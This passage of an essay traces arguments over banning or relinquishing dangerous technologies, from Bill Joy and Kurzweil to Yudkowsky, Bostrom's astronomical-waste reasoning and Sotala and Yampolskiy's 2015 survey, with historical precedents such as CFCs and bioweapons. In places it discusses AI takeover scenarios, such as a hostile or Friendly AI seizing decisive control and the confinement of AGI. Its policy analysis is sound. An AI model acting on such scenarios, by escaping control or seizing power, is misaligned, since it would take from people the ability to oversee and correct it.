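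The laboratory also bought IBM punched-card machines in 1943. To simulate the implosion that would set off the plutonium bomb, operators passed a deck of cards through about a dozen machines for each step of simulated time. Each card spent one to five seconds at each machine, and according to Physics Today, a single problem took three months.

Feynman and Metropolis arranged a contest between the people and the punched-card machines. The people kept up on the first day, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (Archer 2021) ranks the operation among the most advanced punched-card facilities of the war, so keeping up for even a day was impressive. But the machines could work three shifts, while "the girls got tired after a while", Feynman said. The laboratory could also have run three shifts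 of people, at roughly three times the wages. The machines had operators too, most of them women.

Electronic machines made the contest hopeless. The US Army needed firing tables, booklets that told gunners what angle to use for a given distance and allowed for wind and temperature. It paid for ENIAC, an electronic computer built at the University of Pennsylvania, to calculate them faster. For a shell that spends 60 seconds in the air, APS, the American Physical Society, gives these times:

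- about 20 hours for a skilled person with a desk calculator
- 15 minutes for a differential analyzer, a mechanical calculating machine
- 30 seconds for ENIAC.

Calculating a shell's path took a person 20 hours and ENIAC 30 seconds, so ENIAC was 2,400 times as fast. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* puts the hand calculation at 12 hours, which makes the ratio 1,440. ENIAC could finish the calculation before the shell landed.

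If a firing table needed 2,000 trajectories, one person working 2,000 hours a year would take 20 years at 20 hours per trajectory. ENIAC would take less than 17 hours, plus the time people spent setting it up, since it could not store its own program.

The person in this comparison had a desk calculator, and so worked faster than someone with only a pen. A ban on all artificial computation, the widest that Cappelen and colleagues consider, would presumably take away desk calculators too. One of de Prony's adders did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day with a pen. ENIAC did 5,000 a second, so it could have done that day's work in about a fifth of a second.

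By 1952 most of the wartime computing groups had disbanded, and electronic machines were replacing those that remained. Some human computers found work operating the new machines, while others checked the machines' programs by recalculating the results.

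## Relinquishment, 2000 to 2005, and the record of technologies given up

Bill Joy, one of the computer industry's best-known engineers, had developed the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an article for *Wired* magazine, he called for the "relinquishment" of technologies that he feared could wipe people out, including some that his own industry was working towards. Relinquishment means choosing not to develop a technology that people could develop, and it remained the usual word for this option until about 2015.

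Joy's worry began in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book about people merging with robots. One passage describes two futures in which machines do everything better than people. In the first, people hand over so many decisions that switching the machines off would amount to suicide. In the second, a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs everyone else. Butler had described something like the first future and Herbert something like the second. The passage turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. Joy called his actions criminally insane but thought the reasoning needed an answer.

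### Why Joy feared self-replication more than the bomb

Joy wrote about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (which manipulates matter at the scale of atoms) and robotics, including intelligent machines. He thought they posed a different threat from nuclear weapons because their products could copy themselves, so one engineered virus or robot could become many, while a bomb explodes only once. Building a nuclear weapon also took rare materials and large facilities. Joy expected the new technologies to need neither, so that knowledge alone would let a small group, or even one person, cause mass destruction.

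He therefore wanted to limit the pursuit of some knowledge, as well as its use. Inspectors can guard uranium, but people can copy an idea freely, and nobody can take it back once it is known.

Joy reached this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. Escaping into space would leave most of humanity behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed an immune system of tiny machines to destroy dangerous replicators, but Joy thought it might attack the living world it was meant to protect. He doubted that anyone could build a safe defence in time.

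He knew scientists would object to limits on inquiry, but argued that open inquiry was not worth a clear danger of extinction. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more. Physicists had once used a much stricter standard. Before the first atomic test, some feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, recounts that Arthur Compton thought it better to lose the war than to accept a three-in-a-million chance of that happening. Leslie's figure is 100,000 times as high, but it is one philosopher's judgement of the risk from all causes, whereas the physicists could calculate their risk and eventually rule it out.

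Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, denied that anyone could make the judgements Joy was asking for. In a reply excerpted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he wrote that people cannot agree even in hindsight whether cars have been good or bad on balance, so they can hardly decide in advance which inventions to forgo. This is a good objection to weighing every consequence of a technology. But Joy needed only to identify technologies that might kill everyone, and people can sometimes do that without judging a technology's overall effect.

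Joy was partly wrong about the form the danger from AI would take, because training the most capable systems has turned out to need large facilities full of specialised chips. But a trained system is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it, although they still need chips to run it. Joy thought the United States had abandoned biological weapons because they would take enormous effort to create but others could then duplicate them easily. Similarly, a country that trains a dangerous AI system does the hardest part of the work for anyone who can steal it.

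### Kurzweil's narrower ban

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers and often defended him against people who thought the technologies impossible, but the two disagreed about how much to give up. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argues that nobody can relinquish a field as broad as nanotechnology, because it results from a trend towards smaller parts across all of technology. He adds that stopping the field would take treatments away from people with cancer and, in a competitive economy, would be "economic suicide" for a company or a country.

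Kurzweil's alternative was "fine-grained" relinquishment, which gives up only the dangerous parts of a field. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had proposed that nanotechnologists never build anything that can replicate in a natural environment. Kurzweil also suggested banning machines that carry their own instructions for replication. Replicating machines would instead have to get the instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them.

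This proposal is hard to reconcile with another of Kurzweil's arguments. He quotes Kaczynski's claim that nobody can remove the bad parts of modern technology and keep the good ones, and agrees that the two are deeply entangled. If they were as entangled as Kaczynski thought, fine-grained relinquishment would fail too. It can work only where somebody finds a harmful part that can be separated from the useful ones, as self-replication might be in nanotechnology.

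Kurzweil had more trouble finding a part of AI that could be given up on its own. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, report that he thought regulation and partial relinquishment might not be enough for AGI. His best hope was for society to foster good values, which the machines might then come to share. A ban on superintelligence that spares today's products is an attempt at the fine-grained relinquishment he didn't supply. But developers might reach superintelligence by improving those same products, so they would have to know where to stop.

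Kurzweil also warned that a broad ban would drive research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on dangerous expertise. This worry is serious for pathogens, which a small laboratory can handle, but less serious for work that needs billions of dollars, since a criminal group would struggle to raise the money or hide the building. Driving work underground would also slow it down, and he does not consider how much that delay would be worth.

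Another reply to Joy, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), dismisses his thoughts about relinquishment as "unrealistic". In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argued that only a worldwide totalitarian system could halt progress in all these fields. Joy had admitted that checking compliance would reduce people's privacy and freedom. But Kurzweil's own plan included computer-assisted police surveillance, so he too was asking people to give up some privacy.

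Kurzweil offered the computer virus as a test case, a self-replicating program that people had learned to live with. He estimated that the harm from viruses was less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers and networks. He conceded that viruses rarely kill anyone, but saw this as a reason for optimism because people would respond much more intensely to a lethal threat. However, defenders of computer networks learned by repairing the damage after each attack, and nobody could learn this way from an attack that left no survivors.

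### Hughes's objections to a ban

James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, also took the dangers seriously. He thought governments would never ban technologies with so many peaceful uses, and would need to keep studying dangerous ones to defend themselves against anyone who cheated. A complete ban on work with smallpox or Ebola, for example, would hold back vaccines.

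He added that nature poses apocalyptic risks too, and that renouncing technology might be more dangerous over several decades than developing it. How far this supports building AI depends on the size of the natural risks. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite estimates that an asteroid threatens civilisation at most about once in 100,000 years, or 0.1% per century. Anyone who puts the risk from AI at even 1% would be foolish to build it mainly as a defence against asteroids. Epidemics are a stronger reason to continue research, though mostly medical research.

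Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise an earlier work in which Hughes argued that if one country outlaws a technology, its development will move to another. Hughes also thought that no clear line separates safe AI research from dangerous research. His first objection applies to national bans, and Joy ultimately wanted the whole species to agree. But Joy's favourite precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, and the Soviet Union kept making them.

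The second objection is harder to answer. Joy himself wrote that a ban is harder to check when forbidden work is harder to tell from legitimate work. A nuclear test releases radioactivity, but a program that is about to become dangerous produces no sign that obvious. Joy hoped that companies would open their work to inspectors in return for better protection of their intellectual property, and that scientists would take an oath and report colleagues who broke it.

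Hughes wanted international agencies that could inspect laboratories everywhere, with penalties up to military force. He conceded that this might sound as quixotic as calling for abolition. An agency with such powers could also enforce a ban. The practical difference is that governments would presumably be more willing to create one if they could keep the profitable uses of the technology.

### McKibben's case for enough, and de Garis's war

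The environmentalist Bill McKibben wanted people to stop for reasons that do not depend on an accident. In his 2003 book *Enough*, he warns that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology could take people past a point of no return and leave human life without meaning. In a hostile review, *Enough already*, Ronald Bailey quotes him as calling these "the most anti-choice technologies" anyone had ever thought of. McKibben expected them to take away first the liberty of parents and then the freedom of every later generation. This makes sense if parents must enhance their children to keep up with everyone else's, and the children cannot undo what their parents chose.

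McKibben admired how the Amish think about a technology before deciding whether to adopt it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Please, sir, could I have less?'*. An Amish community can refuse a technology and keep its way of life while its neighbours use it. The Amish are therefore a good model for preserving meaning but a poor one for preventing extinction, because refusing to build a dangerous machine doesn't protect a community from one that somebody else builds. The reviewer also notes that McKibben admitted only authoritarian governments had come close to denying progress.

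In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to build artificial brains, forecast a war between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who would kill to prevent it. He thought billions could die. The Erewhonians fought a similar war in Butler's novel.

No such war has happened, though governments have gone to war over whether another country was complying with a restriction. Hughes points out that the United Nations' failure to make Iraq cooperate with weapons inspectors was one of the American government's reasons for invading in 2003. The American government's claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories was false. Poor checks can therefore make a ban dangerous even when nobody is breaking it. Good checks would reduce this danger, but they would do little to prevent the war de Garis described, because his Cosmists would break the ban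 openly.

### What people have given up

Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, complained that technological prophets leave out how society tempers technology, which makes the future look unavoidable. The table lists some of the best-known historical cases of restraint, which offer a way to test whether Brown and Duguid were right.

| Technology | Who gave up what | How long | How anyone checked | Substitute |
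|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms in Japan | The Tokugawa government restricted who could make and own guns | Early 1600s to the 1850s | Licensed gunsmiths and tight control of foreign trade | Swords and bows, in a country at peace |
| Biological weapons | The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969; a treaty has bound its members since 1975 | More than 50 years, with serious violations | No inspections | Nuclear weapons, for the superpowers |
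| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | Biologists paused some experiments | About seven months in 1974 and 1975, then strict guidelines | Colleagues, and later funding agencies | Weakened bacteria and sealed laboratories |
| Human cloning | Many governments forbid making a cloned baby | Since the late 1990s in most cases | National law and medical regulation | Other fertility treatments |
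| Heritable gene editing | Many governments forbid editing embryos that will become babies | Since before it was practical, with a known breach in 2018 | National law and medical regulation | Screening embryos for disease |
| CFCs (gases used in fridges and sprays) | Nearly every country ended most production | Since 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones | Production reports, trade rules and air samples | Other gases |
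| Nuclear power | Some countries closed their reactors | Since 1990 in Italy and 2023 in Germany | Reactors are hard to hide | Coal, gas, wind and solar power |

The Japanese case is the longest and the least like a ban. The government kept its own guns, and many villagers used guns to scare animals away from crops. Japan could do without better weapons because it was at peace and had little contact with foreigners, until American warships arrived in 1853. McKibben used this case and China's retreat from ocean voyages in the 1400s to argue that people can give up a technology. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that Japan fought in the Second World War and China now has a navy. This shows that the restraint was temporary, but two centuries without a dangerous technology would still be very valuable. The example's greater weakness is that Japan's restraint lasted only while countries that had kept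 improving their weapons stayed away.

The ban on biological weapons shows how a treaty can fail without anyone being sure that it has. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which by the 1980s was using genetic engineering on smallpox and other diseases. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992. In the 1990s governments discussed adding inspections to the treaty, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft plan, partly to protect the secrets of its drug companies and of its defensive research.

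Cheating on CFCs was much easier to catch. In 2018 scientists reported that one of the banned gases was entering the atmosphere faster than legal sources could explain. Other scientists traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The offenders couldn't stop the gas from drifting to other countries, where instruments detected it. They also had less to gain than a government with a secret weapon, because other gases did almost the same job.

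Countries can sometimes give up a technology without a treaty. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, observes that countries have barely pursued genetic changes to people, though they have no explicit agreement against it and it might make them more competitive. He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Most researchers thought the technique too risky for the children, and embryo screening already offered many families a safer way to avoid inherited disease.

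The norm and the law failed to stop He Jiankui before he acted. Society could tolerate that failure because it put only a few children at risk. A ban on superintelligence might have to prevent the first violation. People can therefore have a good record of restraint in human genetics and still be far too unreliable to keep such a ban.

The pause on recombinant DNA was even more informal. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments, and early the next year scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. They could then resume most of the work because they had found ways to contain it. Biotechnology companies did not yet have much money at stake, so the biologists could settle the matter largely among themselves.

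Nuclear power shows that people will hold back even a technology with large economic value. Some countries closed their reactors after accidents at home or abroad frightened the public, and they could do so because other kinds of power station also make electricity. Their neighbours mostly kept reactors running. This matters little to a campaigner who wants to reduce the chance of a local accident, but it would be a complete failure for somebody trying to prevent a worldwide catastrophe.

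Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, lists many other valuable technologies that concerns about safety or ethics have slowed. American regulators stopped human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s until the 2000s, though the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The list also includes fracking and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). The prospect of profit does not always get a technology developed, even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939.

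Grace is guessing at the economic value of some of these technologies, and she chose them because people had held back. Her cases can show that restraint is common, but not how often it succeeds. Most are cases of delay, so they are better evidence that AI could be slowed than that it could be abolished. The strep A case is also a warning that excessive caution can kill people.

The attempt to relinquish nuclear weapons failed. After the Second World War the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer worked on a plan for countries to hand dangerous nuclear work to an international agency. Joy calls this a form of relinquishment. The United States presented a version to the United Nations in 1946, with penalties that made it harder for the Soviet Union to accept, and the members never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Neither country trusted the other enough to give up a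 decisive weapon. Difficulty of detection doesn't explain the failure, because inspectors could have monitored uranium more easily than most of the technologies in the table.

### How AI differs from the precedents

The more lasting restraints forbade something fairly specific and let people keep most of what they wanted from the wider field. The ban on biological weapons still allowed vaccines, and people still had working fridges after the end of CFCs. States that gave up a weapon usually had a better one or no immediate enemy. Nobody in these cases gave up a technology that might be useful for nearly everything. Sotala and Yampolskiy gave AI's wide usefulness as their main reason for rejecting relinquishment in 2015.

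How much this counts against a ban on AI depends on the scope of the ban. None of these cases is a precedent for giving up all machine learning, which people use in almost every industry. A ban on superintelligence is closer to the ban on heritable gene editing, which leaves other uses of the technique legal. But embryo screening can replace some uses of gene editing, while current AI may be a poor substitute for superintelligence if superintelligence could cure most diseases. The expected benefits of superintelligence would continue to give people a reason to break the ban.

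Profit also makes AI harder to give up. CFC producers could sell replacement gases, so some of them stood to gain from a ban. An AI company could keep selling its existing systems under a narrow ban, but it would lose the larger product it and its investors hope for. AI companies therefore have more reason to oppose a ban than most of the biologists at Asilomar had to oppose a pause. Public alarm could still overcome their opposition, as it did with some electricity companies that owned reactors.

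The military value of AI may be the greatest obstacle to giving it up. A government that expects superintelligence to decide the next war would see this as much more like giving up nuclear weapons than CFCs. The American decision to give up biological weapons is an encouraging precedent only if governments come to believe that AI would be similarly unreliable or would soon spread to their enemies.

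AI is easier to control than biological weapons in one respect, because it depends on manufactured chips. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, noticed that progress in computing depended on a few expensive factories that governments could regulate and nobody could build in secret. Production of the most advanced chips is still highly concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines needed to print them.

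This weakens one of Hughes's objections. He wrote in 2007 that the idea of a "facility" was irrelevant to AI research, so any surveillance would have to cover the world's whole information network. Inspectors today could start with chip factories and large data centres. If the rule limited the amount of computing, as the treaty Scher and colleagues propose would, inspectors would not have to judge whether a researcher's purpose was safe or dangerous. Inspectors of biological laboratories have no comparable measure, because a small amount of work on a pathogen can be enough to make a weapon.

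Control of chips is still only partial, because companies have already sold a great many and better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computing. The computer scientist Anthony Berglas once proposed that governments outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones, but later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed anyone could restrict hardware effectively. The concentration of chipmaking could help governments enforce a ban for years or perhaps decades, but it may fade as more countries learn to make advanced chips. A permanent ban would need every country with the necessary skill to keep taking part.

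## How AI safety came to assume the machines would be built, 2001 to 2015

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose early writing did much to set the direction of AI safety, saw no point in attempting a ban that would fail as soon as one capable country dropped out. A self-taught researcher, he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from the intelligence explosion that Good had predicted.

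Yudkowsky's first long work on AI safety, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), assumed that thinking machines would be built. He described the goal of AI research as creating a mind at or above the human level, and treated whether that mind would benefit the world as a further question. He called an AI "Friendly" if it could make plans in the real world and those plans helped people without harming them, and he set out to determine how to design one.

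### How many people have to cooperate

Yudkowsky (2008) explained in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* why he preferred working on the machine to working against it. He sorted plans for reducing risk by whose cooperation they need:

- A unanimous strategy needs everyone, because one person or small group can wreck it by refusing.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large body, such as a country's voters or the United Nations.
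- A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent, determination and money.

He argued that halting or relinquishing a technology was impossible because it usually takes unanimous agreement. Slowing a technology takes a majority, while speeding one up takes only a local effort. He didn't rule out winning a majority, but thought it would take decades and some luck, and warned that history books mostly cover the movements that succeeded. He advised people not to attempt such a campaign unless they were willing to give their whole lives to it. He thought raising a hundred million dollars would be hard, but far easier than changing world politics.

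The right strategy also depends on how AI develops. If AIs improve slowly and no single one can do catastrophic damage, Friendly AIs could restrain the rest, and laws that most researchers obey might be enough. Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps in intelligence were more likely. The first AI to cross some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself, might determine everyone's future, much as humans came to dominate the earth after becoming slightly more intelligent than chimpanzees. Somebody would have to make that AI Friendly at the first attempt, but they would only have to succeed once, because a Friendly AI could prevent anyone from building a hostile one.

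He considered one scenario hopeless, in which a single hostile AI could destroy humanity despite the efforts of every Friendly one, and no AI could stop people from building more. Sooner or later, people would build a hostile one. Agreeing to build only AIs of limited ability would not help, since somebody else would eventually build an unlimited one.

A ban faces the same problem, which gets worse as more groups become able to build a dangerous AI. If 200 groups could each build one, and each independently had a 99% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them would hold back would be about 13%. With five groups, it would be about 95%. In the 2000s it seemed possible that a small team might build AGI on modest hardware, which made the larger number realistic. Training the most capable systems has since become expensive enough to bring the number down, at least for now.

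Yudkowsky's classification also makes a ban look harder than it is. A ban doesn't have to persuade everybody, just as laws against murder work reasonably well without murderers' consent. If enough powerful countries agree to stop the others, a ban becomes a majoritarian strategy. He might have replied that enforcement would be too slow, since he imagined an AI that gained control of molecular machinery within about a week of becoming able to work out how proteins fold. But inspectors would be looking for the project to build such an AI, and the project would presumably take much longer than a week.

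His own plan needs worldwide enforcement too. The Friendly AI would provide it by preventing hostile AIs everywhere, though only its builders would have agreed to this. The plan also encourages a race, since any group that thinks it is more careful than its rivals has a reason to finish first.

Yudkowsky thought that preparing for a sudden jump would do no harm if the jump never came, because people could then switch to making most AIs Friendly. This is true of safety research. But if political campaigns take decades, people who put one off may find it is too late to start.

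He also considered making people cleverer instead, but chose AI at the start of his career, mainly because he didn't expect human enhancement to arrive in time. Upgrading a brain, he argued, is like enlarging a living bird until it can do the work of a Boeing 747, when it would be easier to build the aircraft. This argument is reasonable if others are going to build AI anyway. But if a ban held, enhancement wouldn't have to arrive before AI, so the argument doesn't work against people who want both enhanced humans and a ban.

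Yudkowsky later changed his mind about politics. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, argues that governments can halt work on superintelligence while medicine and other technologies continue.

### What "eventually" proves

In 2008 Yudkowsky also found it implausible that humanity would continue indefinitely without anything smarter ever coming into existence. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar claim about technology in general. His technological completion conjecture holds that people will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities if scientific and technological effort does not stop. *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, EA Forum, extends this to every capability the laws of physics allow. It lists *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) among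 the places where he proposed the conjecture.

The conjecture is about capabilities, and people can often get a capability in more than one way. A cure for a disease might come from a superintelligence, or from a million well-trained biologists working for two centuries. Unless some important capability is out of reach without a superintelligence, the conjecture does not imply that one will be built.

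The condition about effort is also ambiguous. Suppose governments end AI research but leave the rest of science alone. If the conjecture requires effort only in science as a whole, it implies that somebody will still build AI, so the ban will fail. But abolitionists and their opponents disagree about whether such a ban can last, so the conjecture can't be used to settle the question. If the conjecture requires continued effort in AI, the ban makes the condition false, and the conjecture implies nothing about whether AI will be built.

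Even if somebody will definitely build superintelligence one day, stopping it now could still be worthwhile, just as doctors are worth having although everyone eventually dies. If a superintelligence built in 20 years would have a 30% chance of destroying humanity, and one built in 120 years would have a 10% chance, then a century's delay would remove two thirds of the risk. It would also let several generations live out their lives.

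An argument from "eventually" to "there is no point in stopping" therefore needs another premise. It could be that waiting doesn't make the machines any safer, perhaps because researchers can learn to control them only by building them. It could also be that waiting makes them more dangerous.

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe how the second could happen. If hardware improves faster than the software for AGI, the first AGI will arrive in a world with enough cheap computing to run thousands or millions of copies, a situation called a compute overhang. A ban on AI research that did not restrict chipmakers could create one. If the computing power available for a given price doubled every two years, it would grow about 1,000-fold during a 20-year halt.

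Nobody knew when such an overhang would begin. They cite estimates of the brain's processing power including 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of November 2012 reached about 10^16, a hundred times the lower figure but a tenth of the higher one, although the units are not strictly comparable. In any case, an overhang is at least as good a reason to include chips in a ban, as Berglas once proposed, as it is to have no ban.

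Competition is a better argument for inevitability, and Butler's Erewhonian author had already made it. Competitive pressure applies now, not just in the long run, so it is an obstacle to a ban. But it depends on what competitors expect of each other, and agreements and inspections can change those expectations. So while the conjecture makes a ban sound impossible, the competitive argument implies only that it would be politically difficult.

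Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help make it so, because the people most worried about it won't try to stop it and its developers will face less opposition. This effect was probably small in 2008, when few people worried about superintelligence and they had little influence, but it matters more as their numbers and influence grow.

### Slowing the dangerous and speeding the protective

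In 2002 Bostrom proposed that people slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. This became known as differential technological development. Even if every technology arrives eventually, people may be able to choose the order in which they arrive.

Yudkowsky used the same idea to compare AI with nanotechnology, asking which would help with the other. He argued that a Friendly AI could help people deal with dangerous nanotechnology, while the enormous computers nanotechnology would provide would make AI easier to build but no easier to make Friendly. He therefore wanted Friendly AI to come first.

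A simple model shows what the principle requires. Let *A* be the number of years until somebody can build a dangerous AI, and *S* the number of years until researchers know how to make one safe. People are safe from this danger if *S* is no greater than *A*. If *A* is 40 and *S* is 60, they can close the gap equally well by finishing safety research 20 years sooner or by delaying AI for 20 years.

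Under Yudkowsky's classification, one well-funded group could speed up safety research, but slowing AI would take a majority, so a small community with a little money could reasonably begin with the research. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity*, which recommended Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter as core reading, listed several responses to AI risk, including raising awareness, forming a Friendly AI team, pursuing differential technological development and studying how to confine an AGI. None of these involves stopping anyone from building AI, although differential development allows for some unspecified slowing.

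The principle can also be hard to apply. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that better communication networks might make AGI more dangerous by giving it more machines to reach, or might resist attack better. Researchers have disagreed even about work on AGI itself. Yudkowsky thought this work dangerous until people had solved the philosophical problems of making AGI safe. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-author Joel Pitt replied that people should start early, because it would be safer to develop AGI while primitive hardware kept progress slow.

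### The cost of a second's delay

The moral case against permanently giving up advanced technology comes mainly from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003), an essay that isn't specifically about AI. Bostrom argues that an advanced civilisation could use the energy of stars to support people with good lives, so each year of delay means that some possible lives will never happen.

He gives two estimates of the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. One assumes that people live as simulations on computers powered by the stars, and the other assumes that they have ordinary bodies.

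| | Simulated people | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| People each star can support at once | 10^25 | 10^10 |
| People alive at once | 10^38 | 10^23 |
| Lives lost per second of delay | About 10^29 | More than 10^13 |

The 10^25 comes from dividing the computing power that one star might supply, 10^42 operations per second, by the 10^17 that a human brain might need. The bottom row is based on a life of about a century, or roughly three billion seconds. Even on the lower estimate, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion lives.

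Bostrom concludes that utilitarians who want to maximise total wellbeing should put avoiding extinction ahead of building everything as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a minute fraction of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculates that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

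The figure is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that the stars will be usable for a billion years, and that humanity has a probability *p* of surviving to use them. A delay of *d* years that raises this probability by one percentage point is worthwhile if

(*p* + 0.01)(1 − *d*/1,000,000,000) > *p*.

If *p* is 99%, people should accept any delay of less than 10 million years. If *p* is 50%, the limit is nearly 20 million.

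On the same assumptions, delaying superintelligence for a century wastes one ten-millionth of the stars' useful life, so even a tiny improvement in safety would justify the delay. The bigger drawback of waiting is that something else might kill everyone in the meantime. Even the risk from asteroids, at up to 0.1% per century, could be 10,000 times as great as the loss from the delay itself, though it is small compared with the risk that most people in AI safety see in superintelligence.

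Bostrom's argument therefore supports a pause, even a very long one, but not abolition, because a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential also counts as an existential catastrophe. Humanity would suffer one if it never left the solar system, even if it lived there in peace for a billion years. Grace lists a blunter version among the reasons people have given for not slowing AI: if we never build powerful AI, we will die when the Sun swallows the Earth.

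According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers usually use the phrase "astronomical waste" in a different sense, to mean the loss from never expanding into space. In that sense, a century's pause would cause almost no astronomical waste, but a ban that kept humanity on Earth permanently would cause nearly as much as extinction, differing only by the lives lived on Earth.

The argument gives strange results if followed strictly. Suppose a permanent ban would keep Earth's population at ten billion, and building superintelligence has a 99.9% chance of killing everyone and a 0.1% chance of filling the supercluster with biological people. Over the same period, the gamble has ten billion times the expected value of the ban. Few people would take it, and many would conclude that something is wrong with the method, even if they agree that future lives matter.

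An abolitionist could also argue that humanity might still settle other star systems without superintelligence. Bostrom's lower estimate requires only that people live there. Humans with ordinary computers might get there by themselves, and by his reasoning they could take millions of years to do it. This reply works for a narrow ban on superintelligence, but it is weaker for a ban on all artificial computation, which might make space travel impossible. A strict utilitarian would still object to the narrow ban if it ruled out simulated people, since the table has 10^15 of them for every biological person.

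This argument is also in some tension with the argument from inevitability. If somebody is bound to build superintelligence eventually, then no ban is permanent, and abolition is a delay of unknown length, which Bostrom's reasoning supports if it makes people safer. Someone can consistently worry that a ban might collapse early and that it might last too long, but they cannot consistently dismiss abolition as impossible and also treat its success as a likely catastrophe.

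The conclusion changes if people care mainly about those who exist now or will exist anyway. On this "person-affecting" view, it is no loss that a possible person is never born. Bostrom estimates that sudden extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. He considers this a great disaster, but comparable with ongoing ones such as poverty and disease.

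Speed matters on this view if advanced technology might end ageing, because people who die before it arrives will miss out. Just under 1% of the world's population dies each year, so, very roughly, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point. A total utilitarian would wait 10 million years for the same reduction. Bostrom returned to this conflict in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

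### Relinquishment in the 2015 survey

By the early 2010s there were enough proposals about AGI to warrant a survey. Kaj Sotala, a past MIRI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville wrote one, which MIRI first published and described as a 60-page report with more than 250 references. A journal version, dated 2015, came out in December 2014.

They divided the proposals into actions for society, outside restraints on an AGI, and designs that would make an AGI safe from within. Relinquishment has its own section under actions for society, but it gets only about a page. The proposal to do nothing gets about two pages, and restraints and designs get about ten.

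The survey discusses two forms of relinquishment, outlawing AGI and restricting hardware. One argument for outlawing AGI, from a group led by Yueh-Hsuan Weng, is unrelated to extinction. The group thought AGI would force society to replace human-centred values with values shared between humans and robots, and considered banning it, either permanently or until somebody found a way to handle the conflict. McKibben's examples of technologies people had given up included the pesticide DDT and, in some Western countries, genetically modified crops. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that DDT had reasonable substitutes, while AGI probably does not, and that American farmers grow modified crops widely.

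They then reject the whole class of proposals as not viable. They write that relinquishment has the same problems as regulation, but to a greater extent. They argue that nobody has ever given up a general, multi-use technology like AGI for good, and that there seem to be no theoretical reasons to expect that anyone could.

The lack of precedent is real, but it is weaker evidence against abolition than it seems. No restraint still in force can yet be shown to last "for good". The world has also never seriously tried to give up a general-purpose technology such as electricity or computing, which partly explains why it has never succeeded. It is fair to conclude that abolition would be unusually difficult. But nobody has ever controlled something far more intelligent than people either, and Sotala and Yampolskiy do not treat that as a reason against research into safe AGI.

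Their own discussion of regulation partly contradicts the other ground, because it gives three theoretical reasons to think a ban could work. They cite Carl Shulman's suggestions that AGI might be so destabilising that world leaders would cooperate more than usual, and that machines could act as inspectors, reporting treaty violations without revealing other secrets. They also note that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which surveillance might detect.

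Incentives can also favour a ban. Suppose a government values today's world at 1, winning the race to AGI at 2 and a catastrophe at 0. If it thinks AGI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, building it is worth 1.8, so the government will prefer to build. If it thinks the chance is 60%, building is worth only 0.8, so the government will prefer to halt as long as its rivals also stop. Whether a ban can work therefore depends on how dangerous governments think AGI is and how well they can check that their rivals have stopped.

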